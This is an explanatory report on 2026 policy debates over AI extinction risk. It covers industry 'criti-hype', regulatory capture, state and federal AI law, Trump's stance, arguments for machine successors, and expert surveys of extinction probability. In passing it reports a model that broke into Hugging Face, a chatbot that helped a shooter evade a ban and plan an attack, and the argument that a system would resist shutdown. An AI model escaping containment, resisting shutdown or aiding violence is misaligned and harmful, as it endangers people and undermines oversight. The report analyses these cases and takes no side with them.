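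Kaplan would "limit what we are permitted to do with AI" rather than how capable it can be, because the same ability can do harm or good. An AI that could design a deadly virus might also design a vaccine against it, and banning that ability would prevent both. This offers limited reassurance, because a virus spreads by itself, while people have to test a vaccine, manufacture it and give it to billions of others.

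Kaplan wants independent experts to monitor, test and approve at least the more powerful systems. Some advocates of pacing want much the same. He differs from them mainly in the purpose of the tests, which he would use to promote good uses and suppress harmful ones rather than to slow development as a whole.

Richards and colleagues would keep autonomous AI out of the chain of command for nuclear weapons and fund research into manipulation by AI. They would not design regulation around superintelligence. Limits on publishing models, for example, might stop a dangerous system from spreading but might also make it harder for outsiders to inspect AI or compete with the largest companies.

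According to Robbins, Pinker's safeguards include liability, which would make companies pay for the harm their systems do. Nobody would be alive to claim damages after an extinction, but liability could still help beforehand, since a company that had to pay for every small escape would have a reason to prevent larger ones.

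## The case that talk of extinction serves the industry and hides present harms

Some of the AI companies' fiercest opponents also reject the extinction argument. They include the journalists Natasha Lennard and Paris Marx, the science writer Philip Ball, and Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute. They write more than Thorstad or Pinker do about who gains when people believe a machine will seek power, and less about how it might come to do so.

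Their word for what they object to is "criti-hype". Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech coined it for "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype", as Richard Seymour explains in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). The charge usually combines four claims about warnings of extinction:

- They advertise AI's power.
- They bring the companies money and recruits.
- They lead to rules that only large firms can meet.
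- They draw attention away from harms AI already causes.

These claims need different evidence, and some hold up much better than others.

### Warnings as advertising

A product that could end civilisation must be very powerful, so a warning about it can also work as a boast. *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (Serazio, 2026) makes this argument to Fortune's business readers. The linguist Emily Bender told the BBC that such warnings were part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power", according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026). The timing also looks suspicious, because the September warnings came when AI companies were about to sell shares to the public, as Benthall (2026) points out in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*.

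But the warnings are much older than the share sales, and Benthall acknowledges that the same fears helped to motivate many of the companies' founders. The complaint that AI's power is invented has also become harder to defend. Jones (2026) writes in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, an article for the British campaign Pull the Plug, that there is no evidence of recursive self-improvement. No AI yet improves itself without people, but METR's estimates suggest that AI is already speeding up the development of its successors.

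The staff statements of September 2026 are hard to explain as advertising. Coxon left before his shares vested, and Hubinger's admission that Anthropic had no plan for aligning a superintelligence was unlikely to reassure customers. A marketing campaign would play up fear in public, but Coxon wrote, in a post that Marcus reproduces, that executives and senior researchers tone down their language in the press "to sound sensible" and express fear in private.

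Seymour calls Hubinger's statement officially sanctioned, and if so, making it was less of a sacrifice than it seemed. Émile Torres, a philosopher and historian, sees signs of a coordinated effort to publicise Coxon's resignation. But people who sincerely want to stop something also coordinate their publicity. Seymour does not doubt that Hubinger and Coxon believe what they say, and neither does Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*.

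Once the critics accept that the warnings are sincere, their claim is about the warnings' effect, for which there is little evidence. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, notes that AI shares fell in the days after the warnings, which a successful sales pitch would not cause. But share prices move for many reasons, and a few days of trading are weak evidence of what customers will buy over several years.

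A warning can be true even if the company issuing it profits from it. Companies that sell smoke alarms gain when people worry about fires, but house fires are a real danger. If a company would issue the same warning whether or not the danger was real, hearing it should neither raise nor lower a listener's estimate of the danger. The listener has to look at the argument itself and at what people with less to gain say about it. Geoffrey Hinton, for example, left Google in 2023 so that he could speak more freely about the dangers of AI.

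In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball writes that the real counter-argument is "not about the numbers or probabilities, but the framing". He thinks the industry has cultivated a myth of men so clever that only they can understand what they have made, and that journalists have been too impressed to ask how anyone arrived at a figure like 10%. Journalists should ask, but legislators still have to decide whether the danger is real, and they can't decide that from where the belief came from.

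### Money and recruits

Marcus instead accuses the people who warn of extinction of making the companies they fear richer and more powerful, though he thinks they are sincere. Every time they say that AI will kill everyone, he writes, venture capitalists "toss in billions more". He estimates that these campaigners have raised perhaps a billion dollars themselves, and complains that none of the safety work they sponsored has solved the core problem.

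The industry's early history supports him. OpenAI's founders set it up in 2015 partly because they feared what would happen if Google's DeepMind built powerful AI first. Seymour, citing Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*, says Elon Musk, an early investor, kept telling people that AI could make humanity extinct. Sam Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky, now the best-known advocate of a ban, had helped DeepMind get funding when few people took the idea of human-level AI seriously, and had played a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI.

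Fear of extinction also helps AI companies recruit staff. Seymour describes the reasoning as a justification for building dangerous tools, on the grounds that conscientious people must build them before worse people do. Amodei says people choose Anthropic because of its safety practices, which suggests that this appeal works.

The claim is weaker for recent years. Investors can now see large revenues, and nobody has shown how much less they would have invested if the warnings had stopped. In *The Media Is Failing Us*, Torres (2026) argues that the race began for ideological reasons and that profit became a significant motive only after ChatGPT appeared in 2022. On that account, fear mattered most before ChatGPT, when the companies had little to sell.

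Prohibitionists could accept nearly all of this. Founders and investors were attracted by the message that AI is dangerous and that the right people should therefore build it, and a demand that nobody build it is much less attractive to investors.

### Rules that suit large firms

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Large companies may welcome expensive rules because smaller rivals cannot afford to follow them, or they may help write weak rules to avoid strict ones.

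David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was President Trump's AI czar and still advises him, accuses AI companies of seeking rules that would entrench them. When several chief executives called for slower development in September 2026, he asked why they needed the government's permission to slow down (Bolt, 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*). He said the fear was "becoming a panic" (CBS News, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). He wants product liability to keep developers in check, without a system of official approval (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). Axios reported that after Amodei set out his proposed law in November, Sacks called it "regulatory capture".

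The employees' July letter had already partly answered his question by saying that a company that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals. But a company can still do something alone, and Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait is short enough that his question has some force.

Developers' lobbying is a better test of this argument than their public statements. Altman told the US Senate in May 2023 that he favoured an agency to license the most capable models. The next month Time reported that OpenAI had pressed European officials not to treat general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as high-risk by default. In 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety plans for models costing more than $100 million to train. Anthropic asked legislators to remove a provision that let the state act before any harm occurred, and later said that the amended bill's benefits probably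 outweighed its drawbacks. The governor vetoed the bill. In 2025 Anthropic endorsed a milder California law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

This record doesn't fit Sacks's version of the charge very well. SB 1047 spared small firms, so a company that wanted costly rules to keep newcomers out had little reason to fight it but also little to gain from it. OpenAI's behaviour looks more like the other kind of capture, in which a company praises regulation in general but resists a specific strict bill. Anthropic, by contrast, has moved toward supporting stricter rules. In 2024 it objected to enforcement before harm had occurred, but by November 2026 Amodei wanted the government to be able to block a model during training.

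Amodei's plan could still favour incumbents. Testing and embedded inspectors would cost a new company that has just reached the frontier roughly as much as a rich one, and an agreed limit on the speed of progress could protect whoever was ahead when it began. Competition law normally forbids rivals to make such agreements. The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), on a conservative opinion site, includes a demand that companies stop pretending they need an exemption to "form a cartel". Much would depend on whether public officials or the companies set the limits and chose the inspectors.

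Critics on the left share the suspicion but want the opposite remedy. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) thinks Trump is a fool to say that AI needs no regulation, but also warns against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Sacks also has interests, since technology investors generally gain from lighter rules. Neither his interests nor Amodei's prove either man wrong.

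### What the warnings may crowd out

Critics most often complain that talk of a future catastrophe hides present harms. Lennard calls it "a highly convenient way" to avoid them, whatever the executives believe. She notes that the September warnings arrived just as opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing across party lines. Truthdig's *Discipline and Punish* (2026) adds that the warnings misdirect the industry's opponents as well as its regulators.

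In *The media has the AI threat all wrong*, Marx (2026) is angry that journalists spent weeks on a hypothetical massacre when they could have been asking about a real one in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. On 10 February 2026, a shooter there killed two relatives and then five students and a teacher at a school. OpenAI had earlier banned the shooter's ChatGPT account because of violent scenarios, but its leaders decided not to tell the police. The shooter opened a second account. According to Mother Jones reporting that Marx cites, the chatbot gave advice on avoiding another ban and helped plan the attack over the following eight months.

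Exaggerated claims about AI can also cause harm directly. Branko Marcetic argues in *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (Jacobin, 2026) that such claims encourage armies and hospitals to use systems that are not ready, and make people who do not understand the technology more likely to accept its mistakes.

Ball makes a subtler complaint, that calling machines rogue shifts blame from companies to their products. Reporters wrote that OpenAI's model had "gone rogue" when it broke into Hugging Face. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell blamed OpenAI's poor security, since its engineers had mistakenly left a route to the internet open. She is right about who was responsible, and prohibitionists would add that they also fear careless companies.

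Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether warnings of extinction make ordinary people care less about present harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in total:

| Study | Date | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | February 2024 | 3,000 in the United States |
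| 2 | May 2024 | 1,500 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain |
| 3 | June 2024 | 4,800 in the United States |

The researchers randomly assigned people to read five headlines with short introductions about AI as an existential threat, its immediate harms or its benefits. A control group read none. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later studies, they also rated how likely those outcomes were within ten years and how much they would matter.

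Headlines about existential threats raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause such a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of its capability to cause immediate harms, such as bias, misinformation and lost jobs, also rose, by 0.18 points in the first study and 0.12 in the third, although the increase in the third study was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. People thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

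In the second study, however, people who had read about existential threats rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction, a difference that large would arise by chance about 5.1% of the time, just above the usual 5% threshold. The third and largest study found no such drop, and its estimate was a slight increase of 0.11 points. The second study's result may have been a fluke, but it is a reason to keep the question open.

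The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* treats the question as settled and concludes that the claim of distraction "simply is not true". Hoes is more careful. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, she says only that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" reduce attention to present ones.

The experiments cannot show what happens in a newsroom or a legislature. People rated each risk separately, so worrying about one did not require worrying less about another. A parliament has limited time, and a newspaper that sends its technology reporter to cover extinction may have nobody left to investigate a chatbot. The experiments also measured reactions to a few headlines, whereas the September warnings dominated the news for weeks. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026),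 a review of research, therefore says that Hoes and Gilardi's finding leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

The evidence about institutions is mostly anecdotal, and it is mixed. In 2023, a Nature editorial urged people to stop discussing "tomorrow's AI doomsday". *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to it, notes that the subject had by then reached the White House and Downing Street. The House of Lords called the apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, though its committee would not rule out a catastrophe. In September 2026, British Columbia sued OpenAI over the Tumbler Ridge shooting, during the panic that Marx thought was burying such stories. Bernie Sanders had moved to halt new data centres before moving to ban superintelligence.

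Campaigners may have practical reasons to talk more about present harms. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and argue that concern about AI rises when campaigners describe nearer dangers, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health. They write that messages centred on existential risk have not produced sustained mobilisation.

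### The laws these critics want

The critics share no legislative proposal, and most write more about harms than about remedies. Ball wants urgent legislation on fraud, AI-generated images of child abuse, copyright breaches and political deepfakes. Lennard is most concerned about data centres and the use of AI in war. Gebru says the data centres are not really necessary, according to *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)* (Duran, 2026).

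Gebru, Bender and two co-authors made more specific proposals in 2023, in their reply to the letter calling for a pause. They wanted companies to label synthetic media, document and disclose their training data, and take responsibility for the safety of their products. They also wanted protection for the workers whose labour and writing the companies use.

Some of the laws that would follow from these complaints would help prohibitionists, and at least one might hinder them.

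| Complaint | Law that would address it | Effect on the race to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres pollute and strain power grids | Moratoriums, or limits on energy and water use | Slows it, if developers cannot build elsewhere |
| Armies and police use AI to select targets and watch people | Bans on particular military and surveillance uses | Little, though it keeps AI further from weapons |
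| Companies exploit data workers and replace staff | Labour standards and bargaining rights | Little |
| Companies take personal data and creative work | Privacy law, consent and payment | Makes training somewhat more expensive |
| A few firms hold too much power | Competition law, including break-ups | Could speed it up by adding rivals |

Efforts to reduce present harms and efforts to prevent extinction can conflict over competition policy. Breaking up a dominant AI company might protect customers and democracy, but it would also make a halt to AI development harder to negotiate, because more developers would have to agree.

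Benthall takes another approach, treating risk as the probability of a hazard multiplied by the value of what is exposed to it and by how vulnerable that is. If people fear that AI will help someone design a deadly virus, he argues, the hazard is the virus, which someone might eventually design without AI. He therefore thinks governments should spend more on epidemiology and public health, and deter anyone from making such a virus, with or without AI. This advice is sensible for viruses but less useful against a system that pursues its own aims, because such a system could look for whichever weakness people had not repaired. Benthall does consider that possibility, and proposes studying how people could sabotage the supply of energy and components that AI depends on.

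### Allies up to a point

People worried about present harms and people worried about extinction can ally most easily over data centres. Someone who objects to a new site's noise and water use can sign the same petition as someone who fears what developers will train there. Both groups also want outsiders to inspect the companies and don't trust the companies to regulate themselves.

Torres thinks superintelligence could well cause human extinction, though journalists often count Torres among the critics who dismiss the risk. Tangermann's *Historian Warns That AI Is Likely to Cause Human Extinction* describes an article to that effect in The Washington Post. Torres objects instead to the people who made the argument famous. Torres spent ten years in what they now call the TESCREAL movement, named with an acronym for seven overlapping ideologies that include transhumanism, effective altruism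 and longtermism. Torres says its members want machines to help humanity turn into digital beings and colonise the universe, and that biological humans would then probably die out even if alignment succeeded.

Torres (2026), in *AI Safety, Explained*, therefore calls the field's traditional aims "broadly pro-extinctionist". This description depends on taking "alignment" to mean achieving that particular utopia. Some of the field's founders did hope for something like it. But many researchers now use the word to mean only that a system does what its makers intend, and a person can want that without wanting to give up their biological body.

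The disagreement matters for policy because it concerns how long a ban should last. Yudkowsky and Soares hope that people will one day build a superintelligence safely, and Scott Alexander has written that banning it forever would condemn humanity to "permanent civilizational childhood or an early grave". Torres attacks this view in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (2026) and insists that almost nobody wants machines to run the world. This puts Torres closer than MIRI to the permanent ban in the Sanders–Casar bill. After the November midterms, Torres described plans in *The Overton Window Shifts Toward TESCREAL* (2026) for an institute that would take the argument to newly elected progressives in Congress.

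Others refuse the alliance. Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*, a hostile review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, objects that their position would justify military action that risked killing billions of people. Marx and Jones would not support a law based on a danger they consider science fiction, because they think even arguing on those terms helps the companies. They could still vote for a data centre moratorium if its supporters gave pollution as the reason.

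## The case for building superintelligence anyway

People who want developers to continue give three main reasons, and a person can hold one without the others. Technological optimists think AI will save so many lives and create so much wealth that delay does more harm than good. President Trump and his advisers think the United States must stay ahead of China. A much smaller group thinks it could be acceptable, or even good, for greater minds to replace humanity. The optimists and the administration mostly deny that AI could kill everyone, or treat the danger as too small to matter. Some in the smaller group expect humans to disappear and don't consider that a reason to stop.

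### The cost of delay

The best-known version of the optimists' case comes from Marc Andreessen, who co-founded Netscape and now runs a venture capital firm that invests in AI. He published *Why AI Will Save the World* in June 2023, a week after the one-sentence statement on extinction. He credited human intelligence with most of what has made life better and expected AI to give everyone more of it, including a patient tutor for every child and a tireless collaborator for every scientist. He called the idea that AI would decide to kill people a "category error", arguing that AI is mathematics and code that people build, own and control, with no evolutionary history of fighting to survive. He also complained that nobody had stated the fear as a testable hypothesis.

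*The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, which followed in October, argued that slowing AI down would cost lives because AI could prevent many common causes of death, from car crashes to pandemics. Andreessen called deaths that a suppressed AI would have prevented "a form of murder". He also cited an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that innovators keep only about 2% of the value their technology creates. If that held for AI, the public would lose far more from a delay than the companies would.

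Andreessen cited nuclear power as a warning from history. He thinks the West's excessive caution about it was perhaps the worst mistake of his lifetime. The example is a good one because it shows that refusing a technology can also kill people, even if nobody can name them. A country that rejects reactors still needs electricity and may burn more coal, which causes deadly air pollution.

Andreessen's accusation of "murder" is too strong. Drug regulators also make patients wait, and some die before a good medicine reaches them, but people accept this because untested medicines kill patients too. The accusation holds only if going ahead is nearly safe, which is the point in dispute. Andreessen believes it is mainly because software has no wish to survive, but under the argument from instrumental convergence, a system without that wish would still have reason to avoid being shut down, since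 a shutdown would keep it from achieving its other goals.

Optimists also need to show that the benefits depend on superintelligence. A ban as narrow as the Future of Life Institute's would leave companies free to build programs that read medical scans or design drugs. An optimist could answer that discoveries now come from general reasoning systems, such as the solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, and that better systems will discover more. That answer is stronger against the Sanders–Casar bill, whose rule on precursors could cover models that researchers already use.

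Andreessen's proposals follow from his view of the danger. In his June essay, he said large companies should build AI as fast as they can, but without rules that protect them from competitors. Start-ups should be free to compete, and open-source models should spread without restriction. He wanted governments to use existing laws against people who commit crimes with AI, and to use AI for defence.

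By 2025 some opponents of a ban were conceding more about the dangers. Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* (2025) responded to the Future of Life Institute's October statement with the familiar promise of personalised medicine and automated economies. But it also argued that superintelligence would be disastrous in the hands of terrorists, criminals or hostile states, who would keep building it under a ban. It argued that the only safeguard against a "bad" superintelligence would then be a "good" one, which could find and neutralise it much as antivirus software does with malware. The essay therefore called for faster development, along with international cooperation and "robust governance".

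This argument differs from Andreessen's because it treats the danger as real and offers superintelligence as the remedy. The remedy helps only if somebody can build a good superintelligence. A company that makes antivirus software knows roughly what its product will do, but if nobody knows how to align a superintelligence, the defender's machine is as dangerous as the attacker's.

In 2026 the optimists' case became more openly political. David Sacks has blamed the alarm on a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that includes former Biden officials. Basu (2026) reports in *I am the Hoax Buster* that Sacks and his fellow podcast hosts suggested the September warnings were a coordinated "psyop" tied to the elections and to competition from open-source AI. Basu thinks AI appeals to Trump partly because its benefits are so visible in data centres, power plants and a rising stock market.

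### The race with China

Trump and his advisers want to build superintelligence mainly because they think China will. Vice-President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". Someone could make this argument and still accept that AI might kill everyone, as Dario Amodei does when he worries about authoritarian states taking the lead. Trump, however, says there is hardly any danger.

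Trump was less certain in September 2025, when he told the United Nations that AI could be "one of the great things ever" but also dangerous, according to The Signal's *Trump warns against globalist agendas in UN address, holds bilaterals* (2025). In the same speech he proposed using AI to help verify that countries were not developing forbidden weapons.

On 14 September 2026, two days after Amodei called for a slowdown, Trump published six posts on his Truth Social network. He called himself the "Hoax Buster" and called it a hoax that AI would "take over, consume, and destroy the World". He grouped this with climate change and the investigation into his 2016 campaign's links to Russia. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026) adds that he called opponents of AI and data centres traitors, and asked why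 AI companies wanted regulation that would bankrupt them. That day he also phoned Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, who was on stage at a technology conference in Los Angeles. Trump assured the audience over the speaker that "the robots will not be taking over".

Trump took the same position at the UN General Assembly on 22 September. He said the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI. He compared people warning about AI to those who had predicted that global warming would soon kill everyone (Kovac, 2026, *Trump rejects AI regulation, citing parallels with climate change in UN address*). He said the United States was leading China "by a lot" and that he would not stifle something "bigger than the Industrial Revolution". *Trump at UN* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that he also said American law enforcement agencies would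 rein in the industry if necessary.

Trump announced that American government documents would use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", because "artificial" made the technology sound fake. "It's actually amazing, but we have to be careful," he added. (Stan (2026), in *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN*, found no official transcript that evening, and news outlets' versions of the speech differ slightly.) If officials adopt the new name, a bill to outlaw superintelligence would sound like a bill to outlaw every chatbot, which could affect the debate over a ban.

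The comparison with climate change is a poor argument. Kovac notes that Trump is wrong to call climate change a hoax, and even a failed prediction about the weather would be weak evidence about AI. The people warning about AI are also not "the very same people" who warned about climate change, since they include Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of the companies building AI.

His argument about the race is more serious, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim of a hoax. If "whoever wins super intelligence wins", as Trump told the UN, the technology must be powerful enough to decide a contest between the world's two strongest countries. A machine that powerful would be dangerous if its makers lost control of it. Trump could reply that Americans will keep control, but his argument then depends on whether they know how.

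The claim of a large lead also weakens the case for haste, because a country that is ahead "by a lot" has time to work on safety that a country only just ahead may feel it lacks. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, drew a different lesson from rivalry. In a passage quoted by The Express Tribune's *Trump says US will henceforth call AI 'super intelligence'* (2026), he reminded the assembly that the United States and the Soviet Union recognized "the need to manage shared existential risks" while they were still enemies.

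### Federal rules and state laws

Trump began dismantling federal oversight of AI on his first day back in office, in January 2025, when he revoked Joe Biden's order requiring developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government. Congress has passed no comprehensive law on AI, so many of the binding rules come from the states, and the administration has spent much of its effort trying to block those rules.

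House Republicans tried in 2025 to bar states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1, after both parties and some Republican governors objected that it would harm children's safety and states' rights. On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an executive order instead. Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?* describes its four main instructions:

- The attorney general was to set up a task force to challenge state laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome" national policy.
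- The Commerce Department was to publish an evaluation identifying burdensome state laws.
- The department was also to set conditions that could cost states with such laws some of their federal broadband money.
- White House advisers were to draft a uniform federal standard that would override conflicting state laws.

An executive order cannot cancel a state law, so the administration has to rely on the courts, money and Congress. The federal government first tried to strike down a state AI law in Colorado, which had passed a law in 2024 against discrimination by automated systems. In April 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block that law, and the Justice Department joined the case. Colorado replaced the law with a narrower one the following month, and the court fight over what remains continues.

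Colorado's law has little to do with extinction. California's SB 53, a safety law that Anthropic endorsed, is more relevant. It took effect in January 2026 and carries penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York and Illinois have also passed laws aimed at the largest developers. A federal standard that overrode all these laws without replacing them would remove some of the few American rules on catastrophic risks.

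Congress had not agreed on such a standard by late October. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, drafted one in June that would override state laws for three years. A safety group complained that it did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The states kept legislating. Levy (2026), in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, found that lawmakers were returning with narrower bills after governors blocked broader ones. The new bills covered subjects such as children's use of chatbots, employers' use of AI and preventing catastrophes.

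Trump's promise that law enforcement would rein in the industry is hard to reconcile with this policy. Prosecutors need a law to enforce, and no federal statute forbids companies from building dangerous AI systems. The Justice Department has also said it will not use prosecutions to create new rules for AI.

The administration has been less relaxed about AI in private than the president's posts suggest. *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that by mid-September senior officials had been meeting almost daily for months to plan possible guardrails. The administration has also intervened in the industry case by case. *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Politico report that some AI executives who had backed Trump's deregulation now considered his ad hoc crackdown worse than anything Biden had proposed. These interventions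 suggest that the practical alternative to written rules is a president's discretion, which companies may find harder to plan for. They don't show that officials share the fear of extinction.

The Russian newspaper Kommersant reported in *Белый дом берет судьбу ИИ под свою крышу* (2026) that Trump was due to discuss regulation with the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia on 29 September. On 24 October, Curi reported in *Washington's message to AI execs* (2026) that Washington was losing patience with AI leaders and had come to see them as a political liability.

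In December 2025 Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200, a powerful AI chip, to approved Chinese customers if the American government received a 25% share. This seems to conflict with a policy of beating China, which would mean keeping the best chips from it. Supporters argue that such sales keep China dependent on American technology, but Amodei thinks they give up the lead that would let America slow down.

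### Machines as heirs

Proof that AI was likely to kill everyone would refute Andreessen and Trump, but not necessarily someone who thinks machines should inherit the world. Hugo de Garis's imaginary Cosmists held a view like this, and so do a few real thinkers, though with different conditions.

The roboticist Hans Moravec gave the idea its best-known image in *Mind Children* (1988), which described intelligent machines as the children of human minds. People would live off the machines' work for a time, but eventually the machines would seek their own fortunes and humanity, like an aged parent, would "silently fade away". He thought little need be lost, because the machines could remember almost everything about us, perhaps including how individual minds worked. He also imagined people living on by moving their minds into machines. In *Robot* (1999) he advised giving these descendants every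 advantage and bowing out "when we can no longer contribute".

Moravec described a long and comfortable retirement, which he hoped taxes and laws on robot industries would support. If the laws failed, the handover could look more like the ruinous competition in the passage Bill Joy quoted.

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on training machines by reward, argues mainly that succession is inevitable. In a 2023 talk called *AI Succession* he urged people to prepare for it instead of resisting it. He gave the reasoning in four steps in a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel:

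1. No government or organisation speaks for humanity as a whole, and people do not agree on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at the human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will tend to gain resources and power.

Sutton concludes that power will pass to machines or to people enhanced by technology. He told Patel that the outcome could be good or bad, that people can choose whether to see the machines as their offspring, and that change should be voluntary.

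Even if the four steps of his argument are right, they don't show that anyone should welcome the result or hurry it along. Most people know they will die eventually and still try to avoid dying sooner. The first step is also weaker than it looks, because stopping superintelligence would only require the few countries able to build it to agree not to, without humanity having to agree about how to run the world.

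Daniel Faggella, an American entrepreneur who writes about AI, sets the strictest conditions. He thinks the proper aim of building superintelligence is a "worthy successor", a mind so capable and so morally valuable that people would gladly let it decide the future of life in their place. It would have to be conscious and keep developing new powers and forms of value. He fears that a race between companies or countries would produce an unworthy successor, so he wants governments to coordinate before anybody builds superintelligence.

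Belief in machine heirs can lead to opposite policies. Sutton opposes attempts to keep AI under permanent human control. The Mindplex essay goes further, calling the creation of "mind children" a cosmic duty and urging "full speed ahead", though it expresses hope that ordinary humans will still matter. Faggella would restrain the race for now, which puts him closer in practice to advocates of pacing than to Andreessen.

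### Whether heirs could make up for extinction

Some of the disagreement comes from different definitions of "human". The philosopher Nick Bostrom has defined humanity as "Earth-originating intelligent life", and his colleagues Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill count as human any descendants whose moral status is at least comparable to ours, even if they are not biological. Under definitions like these, a machine could replace every living person without causing human extinction. So two people can agree that extinction must not happen while one of them works towards a future in which nobody has a human body.

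They may also disagree about why extinction would be bad. On one view, the only harm is the suffering and early deaths of the people alive at the time. That view implies that extinction would not be bad if everyone freely chose not to have children, but that a machine that killed eight billion people would do something terrible, and its later achievements would not make up for it.

On another view, the greater loss from extinction is everything that would have come afterwards. The philosopher Derek Parfit, who made this idea famous, argued that the difference between killing 99% of people and killing all of them is far greater than the difference between peace and killing 99%. Some philosophers have estimated that the accessible universe could support at least 10⁵⁸ digital people. Anyone who thinks machines could live those lives, and counts them equally with human lives, may conclude that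 very little of what matters would be lost if machines replaced humanity.

That conclusion has a repellent consequence. If 10⁵⁸ future lives are at stake, the deaths of eight billion people barely affect the total, and killing them to bring about a better population could seem justified. Most people reject this for the same reason they would not let a surgeon kill one healthy patient to save five others. A person does not lose the right not to be killed because someone else could make better use of the world. This is a decisive objection to a violent succession, but it does not apply to Moravec's version, in which people die naturally and leave no human children.

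Even a peaceful end to humanity would need people's consent, which nobody has sought. A company that builds a superintelligence makes a decision for everyone that parents now make for themselves, so Sutton's wish for voluntary change is much harder to satisfy than it sounds. A very persuasive machine might even talk people out of having children, and it would be difficult to tell whether it had manipulated them. The last generations might also suffer. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler argues that much of what people value would lose its point for them if they knew that nobody would come after them.

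Scheffler also lists things that would vanish with us, such as singing, friendship and jokes. Moravec's machines might keep perfect records of these, but the records wouldn't preserve the friendships themselves. Whether machines could have friendships of their own depends partly on whether they could feel anything. A system might solve every problem in physics without experiencing anything, and if only such systems existed, nobody would be there to enjoy the universe. Even a conscious machine could be a poor successor if it cared only about something pointless or cruel.

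Faggella's conditions account for this, but nobody has a reliable test for consciousness in machines, and philosophers have not agreed on what makes a mind valuable. A government that adopted his standard today could not certify any system as worthy. It would have to forbid superintelligence until scientists knew much more, which is close to what the Future of Life Institute asked for in 2025.

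## How likely is extinction, and can the estimates guide law?

Evan Hubinger puts the chance that AI will kill everyone within a decade above 10%, but estimates from other people who know the field vary widely. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy estimates a 99% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI, while Yann LeCun thinks the chance is effectively zero, according to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). When Lina Khan chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, she called her views optimistic because her own figure was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, use her remark to show that people don't agree on which numbers are large. Legislators who want to rely on such a figure need to know what question was asked, who answered it and how they arrived at their answer.

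### What AI researchers answered

The most quoted figures come from a survey that the research group AI Impacts ran in October 2023 and reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2024). The group wrote to everyone it could reach who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals in 2022. The invitation did not mention risk. About 18,500 people received it, and 2,778 (15%) replied.

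Each respondent saw one of three questions about the probability of AI "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Respondents also divided 100% probability among possible long-run effects, from extremely good to extremely bad, of machines that outperform human workers at every task.

| What the question asked about | Answers | Median | Mean |
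|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction or disempowerment from future AI advances, with no time limit | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| The same, because humans cannot control advanced AI, with no time limit | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| An "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as extinction, if such machines exist | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |

Depending on the question, between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%. The means are well above the medians because a minority gave very high answers.

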